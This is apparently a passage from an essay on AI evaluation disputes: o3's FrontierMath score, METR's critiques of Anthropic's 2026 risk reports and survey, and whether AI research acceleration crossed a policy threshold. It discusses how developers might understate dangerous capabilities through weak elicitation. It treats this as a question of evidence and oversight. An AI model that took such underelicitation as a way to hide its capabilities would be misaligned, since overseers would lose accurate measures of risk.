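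OpenAI and Epoch tested slightly different versions of the model. OpenAI staff said the company had tuned the released version, which Epoch tested, for speed and everyday use. In its December test, OpenAI also used a very large amount of computing on each problem, and it may have had a stronger scaffold.

The problems also differed. OpenAI had used an earlier edition of 180 problems and Epoch used 290, but this can't explain the whole gap. Solving 25% of 180 problems means solving 45. If all 45 were also among the 290, the same model would have scored at least 45/290, or about 16%, on the larger set even if it had failed every new problem. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the computing, the scaffold or luck.

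OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. It owned the problems and could see most of the solutions, although Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch did not disclose the funding until the day OpenAI announced o3, and later called the delay a mistake. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

That was a serious failure of disclosure, but it explains little of the gap. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the released version would probably have scored high in Epoch's test too. A better test for leaked answers is to compare the model's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its score on problems whose solutions were withheld, and Epoch set some problems aside for this purpose. Epoch also published a result its funder can't have liked, which counts in favour of its independence.

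OpenAI's December chart had included a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch's later one, but most of the publicity concerned the 25%. A buyer who wanted to know what the product would do needed the 10%, while someone worried about what the technology could do with a lot of money behind it needed the 25%. OpenAI should have made the test conditions as prominent as the score.

### The survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 report

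Two disagreements between METR and Anthropic in 2026 were over what the available evidence showed about a threshold, not over conflicting scores from separate test runs, so comparing scaffolds and token budgets would not have settled them.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. The model scored near the top on most of Anthropic's automated tests, so those tests could no longer show this, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

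METR began its formal review on 6 March, when Anthropic gave it a non-public supplement that included the survey questions. The most important one asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. To answer, the staff had to predict how much better the model would do with more elicitation. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

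Someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. METR pointed out that the answers were consistent with any level of risk from 0% to 50%. Anthropic needed evidence that the risk was very low, and even a unanimous survey could not have provided it. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in a percentage.

Five of the 16 people did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after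 the follow-up, and one had not answered.

Correcting the count changes the result only from 16 out of 16 to 15 out of 16. The follow-up matters more, because before it only 11 of the 16 people (69%) had given the reassuring answer. Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers suggested danger, so anyone who had underrated the model through a similar misunderstanding had no chance to correct their answer. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but it noted that staff might find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by following up with all 16 people and publishing both sets of answers.

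METR also thought the survey's wording could have led staff to give low answers. The title referred to the safety level Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the main question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR doubted that people can judge such things accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The trial suggests that the answers Anthropic's staff gave about Opus 4.6 were a poor measure in either direction, but it gives no reason to think that they underrated the model, because the programmers overrated AI. METR was especially sceptical of people's guesses about the most that better elicitation could achieve with a model they had not used for long.

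Two of METR's objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it assumed that a model would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in fields such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. METR also thought that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people still chose the direction.

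METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by its own test results for Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. A developer that reuses the same weak survey for its next model will not have months of public use to support its conclusion before launch.

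METR published two versions of the review. One assessed Anthropic's risk report as written, and the other accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, including one to the miscounted answer. METR recommends the original version. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Anyone comparing a developer's report with a review should check that both concern the same draft, just as they would check the model version.

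### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026 the question was how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the threshold in the company's July safety policy. A model reaches it when two things are true:

- Anthropic sees or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
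- AI's own contribution is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

This answers one of METR's objections from May, since progress can double without full automation.

In its public risk report of 14 August, Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company said it was less confident in this assessment. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model, Model 2, which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks.

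In the public text, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

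METR was right about the wording. The estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. If, for illustration, the uncertainty around 1.97 followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would lower that chance, but not enough to justify a plain "not yet". Any safety margin above 0.03 would have put the company over the threshold.

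In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's view was very close to the private version of Anthropic's report, and closer to it than the public version was.

METR reached this view from records and interviews, not by eliciting more from the models. Brinsa notes that METR worked between 12 August and 29 October and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Alongside the review, METR published a broader assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing in October. The figures in the two documents are easy to confuse, but they do not all measure the same thing.

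| What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 times |
| Rise in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025, compared with the earlier trend | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same rise under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team for October | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
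| Staff's own sense of how much faster they worked, from informal polls | About 12 times |

The last figure is much higher because it concerns a different quantity. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the computers to run it. Cotra estimates that people would have to work perhaps ten times as fast for overall progress to double. That estimate fits the polls surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its 2025 trial shows why.

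The choice of baseline alone could decide whether progress crossed the policy's threshold. METR's main analysis compared recent progress with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. The threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which could be higher than the average over that period. If it was 20% higher, a speed-up of 1.9 times the average would be only 1.6 times the rate the policy uses (1.9 divided by 1.2). METR warned that a slow stretch before late 2025 might make the later increase look bigger than it was.

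Results can also disagree because they cover different models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single jump hard to believe. Outsiders who had only the public data could therefore reach a different conclusion, just as they could by using a different subset of tasks.

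Elicitation affects the index indirectly, through the benchmark scores it combines. If Anthropic tested its newer models with larger token budgets than its older ones, part of the apparent speed-up could come from better testing. UK AISI found that its trend for hacking was 60% steeper with a larger budget, even when every model got that budget. A precise estimate of the pace of progress would therefore have to include the elicitation effort behind each score.

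Another difficulty is how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. If the pace of progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. On a strict reading, AI must cause the whole doubling, so the company was still below the threshold. But Cotra describes the policy as requiring only that AI be a plausible cause of the faster progress, and 80% would seem to be enough for that. She thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material.

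Cotra also reports that in the same week, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This was a stronger warning than "not yet by a factor of 2", but it came almost three months later, when the company may well have been moving faster. The lawyers who check a filing also have a reason to prefer a warning, because a company can be sued for understating a risk to investors.

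### Evidence that readers can't see

Readers can't repeat METR's reasoning on any of this, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

Outsiders can't tell whether the redacted evidence strengthens or weakens METR's case. Mowshowitz, in a common reading of the redactions, takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to print. He may be right, but evidence with several plausible interpretations could also weaken the case. General news coverage left out most of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the finding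 that the company was working around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. The company's wish not to help competitors is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a less convincing reason to withhold a sentence such as "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2", from which a competitor could learn almost nothing about how to train a model.

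Anthropic's control over METR's publications changed during the year. In the spring the company could veto the whole review, and it removed nothing. In October it had the same power over another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and again redacted nothing. That review drew only on Anthropic's internal report. For the November documents METR kept control of its conclusions, but it had seen far more material, and Anthropic withheld far more from publication. An evaluator with deeper access will often have to publish an argument that readers are less able to check.

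When secrecy prevents the parties from publishing the evidence, somebody with no stake in the result should read all of it. That reader could keep the secrets private and report only whether the evidence supports the public statement. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could act sooner. It may request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August one.

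The parties could also prevent most such disputes by agreeing beforehand on the starting period, the margin, which models to compare and how to treat missing answers. The developer would then publish an estimate with its range, for example "1.97, and plausibly above 2", instead of a verdict.

### Why a gap doesn't prove a motive

Carelessness tends to lower the score on a danger test just as self-interest does, so a low score does little to show which was the cause. A calculation with invented figures shows how little. Suppose we start with a 30% suspicion that a developer held back on purpose. If it did, the chance of a score well below an outsider's is 90%. If it was only careless or rushed, the chance is still 75%. After seeing such a score, our suspicion should rise to

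0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.75) = 34%.

Suppose we also learn that the developer changed its scoring rule after seeing a worrying result, and that this happens in 40% of deliberate cases and 5% of innocent ones. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability that the case is deliberate rises from 34% to about 80%. Evidence about when and why someone made a choice is much more informative than the size of the gap. Registered plans, dated drafts and internal messages can provide it.

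A pattern across many tests can also help, if the errors change direction with the developer's interests. OpenAI used a lot of computing power when it reported o3's mathematics score, but Stein-Perlman found that the company gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks in its tests for dangerous capabilities. A self-interested company would do this, but it might also happen if a research team eager for a record ran one test and a busy safety team ran the other.

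The published cases are also a biased sample, because critics look for gaps that favour a developer and pay less attention to gaps in the other direction. A result that suits the tester can still be correct, and the US government's finding that American models were ahead of DeepSeek's may be an example.

None of the five cases shows a motive. The August report comes closest, because Anthropic knew of a doubt that it included in its private text but left out of the public sentence. But Anthropic did admit to reduced confidence in the public report, and wanting to keep secrets or write simply would explain the shorter sentence as well as wanting to stay below the threshold would.

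| Case | Gap | Technical cause | Who benefited | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's hacking tests, 2024 | 5% against 100% | Tools and attempts; the models also differed | Meta from the low score; Google from the high one | Consistent with the facts, not shown |
| Sonnet on RE-Bench, 2025 | 0.24 against 0.51 for an older model; 0.21 against 0.51 for the same model | Probably attempts, perhaps also the scaffold | Anthropic, from a low score on a danger test | Consistent, not shown |
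| o3 on FrontierMath, 2024–25 | Over 25% against about 10% | Model version, computing and problem set, perhaps also the scaffold | OpenAI, from a high score at launch | Consistent, not shown; the late disclosure of funding is a separate fault |
| Anthropic's February 2026 report | "None" of 16 staff against 15 answers and one missing | Scoring of a missing answer, and a lowest option too broad to show low risk | Anthropic, from a firmer "no" | Consistent, not shown; METR saw no sign of strong pressure |
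| Anthropic's August 2026 report | "Not yet by a factor of 2" against "plausible" that it had crossed | How to read an estimate of about 2, with a wide range, against a threshold of 2 | Anthropic, from staying below the threshold; METR, from a striking finding | Consistent, not shown; Anthropic knew of the doubt, but its reason for omitting it is unknown |
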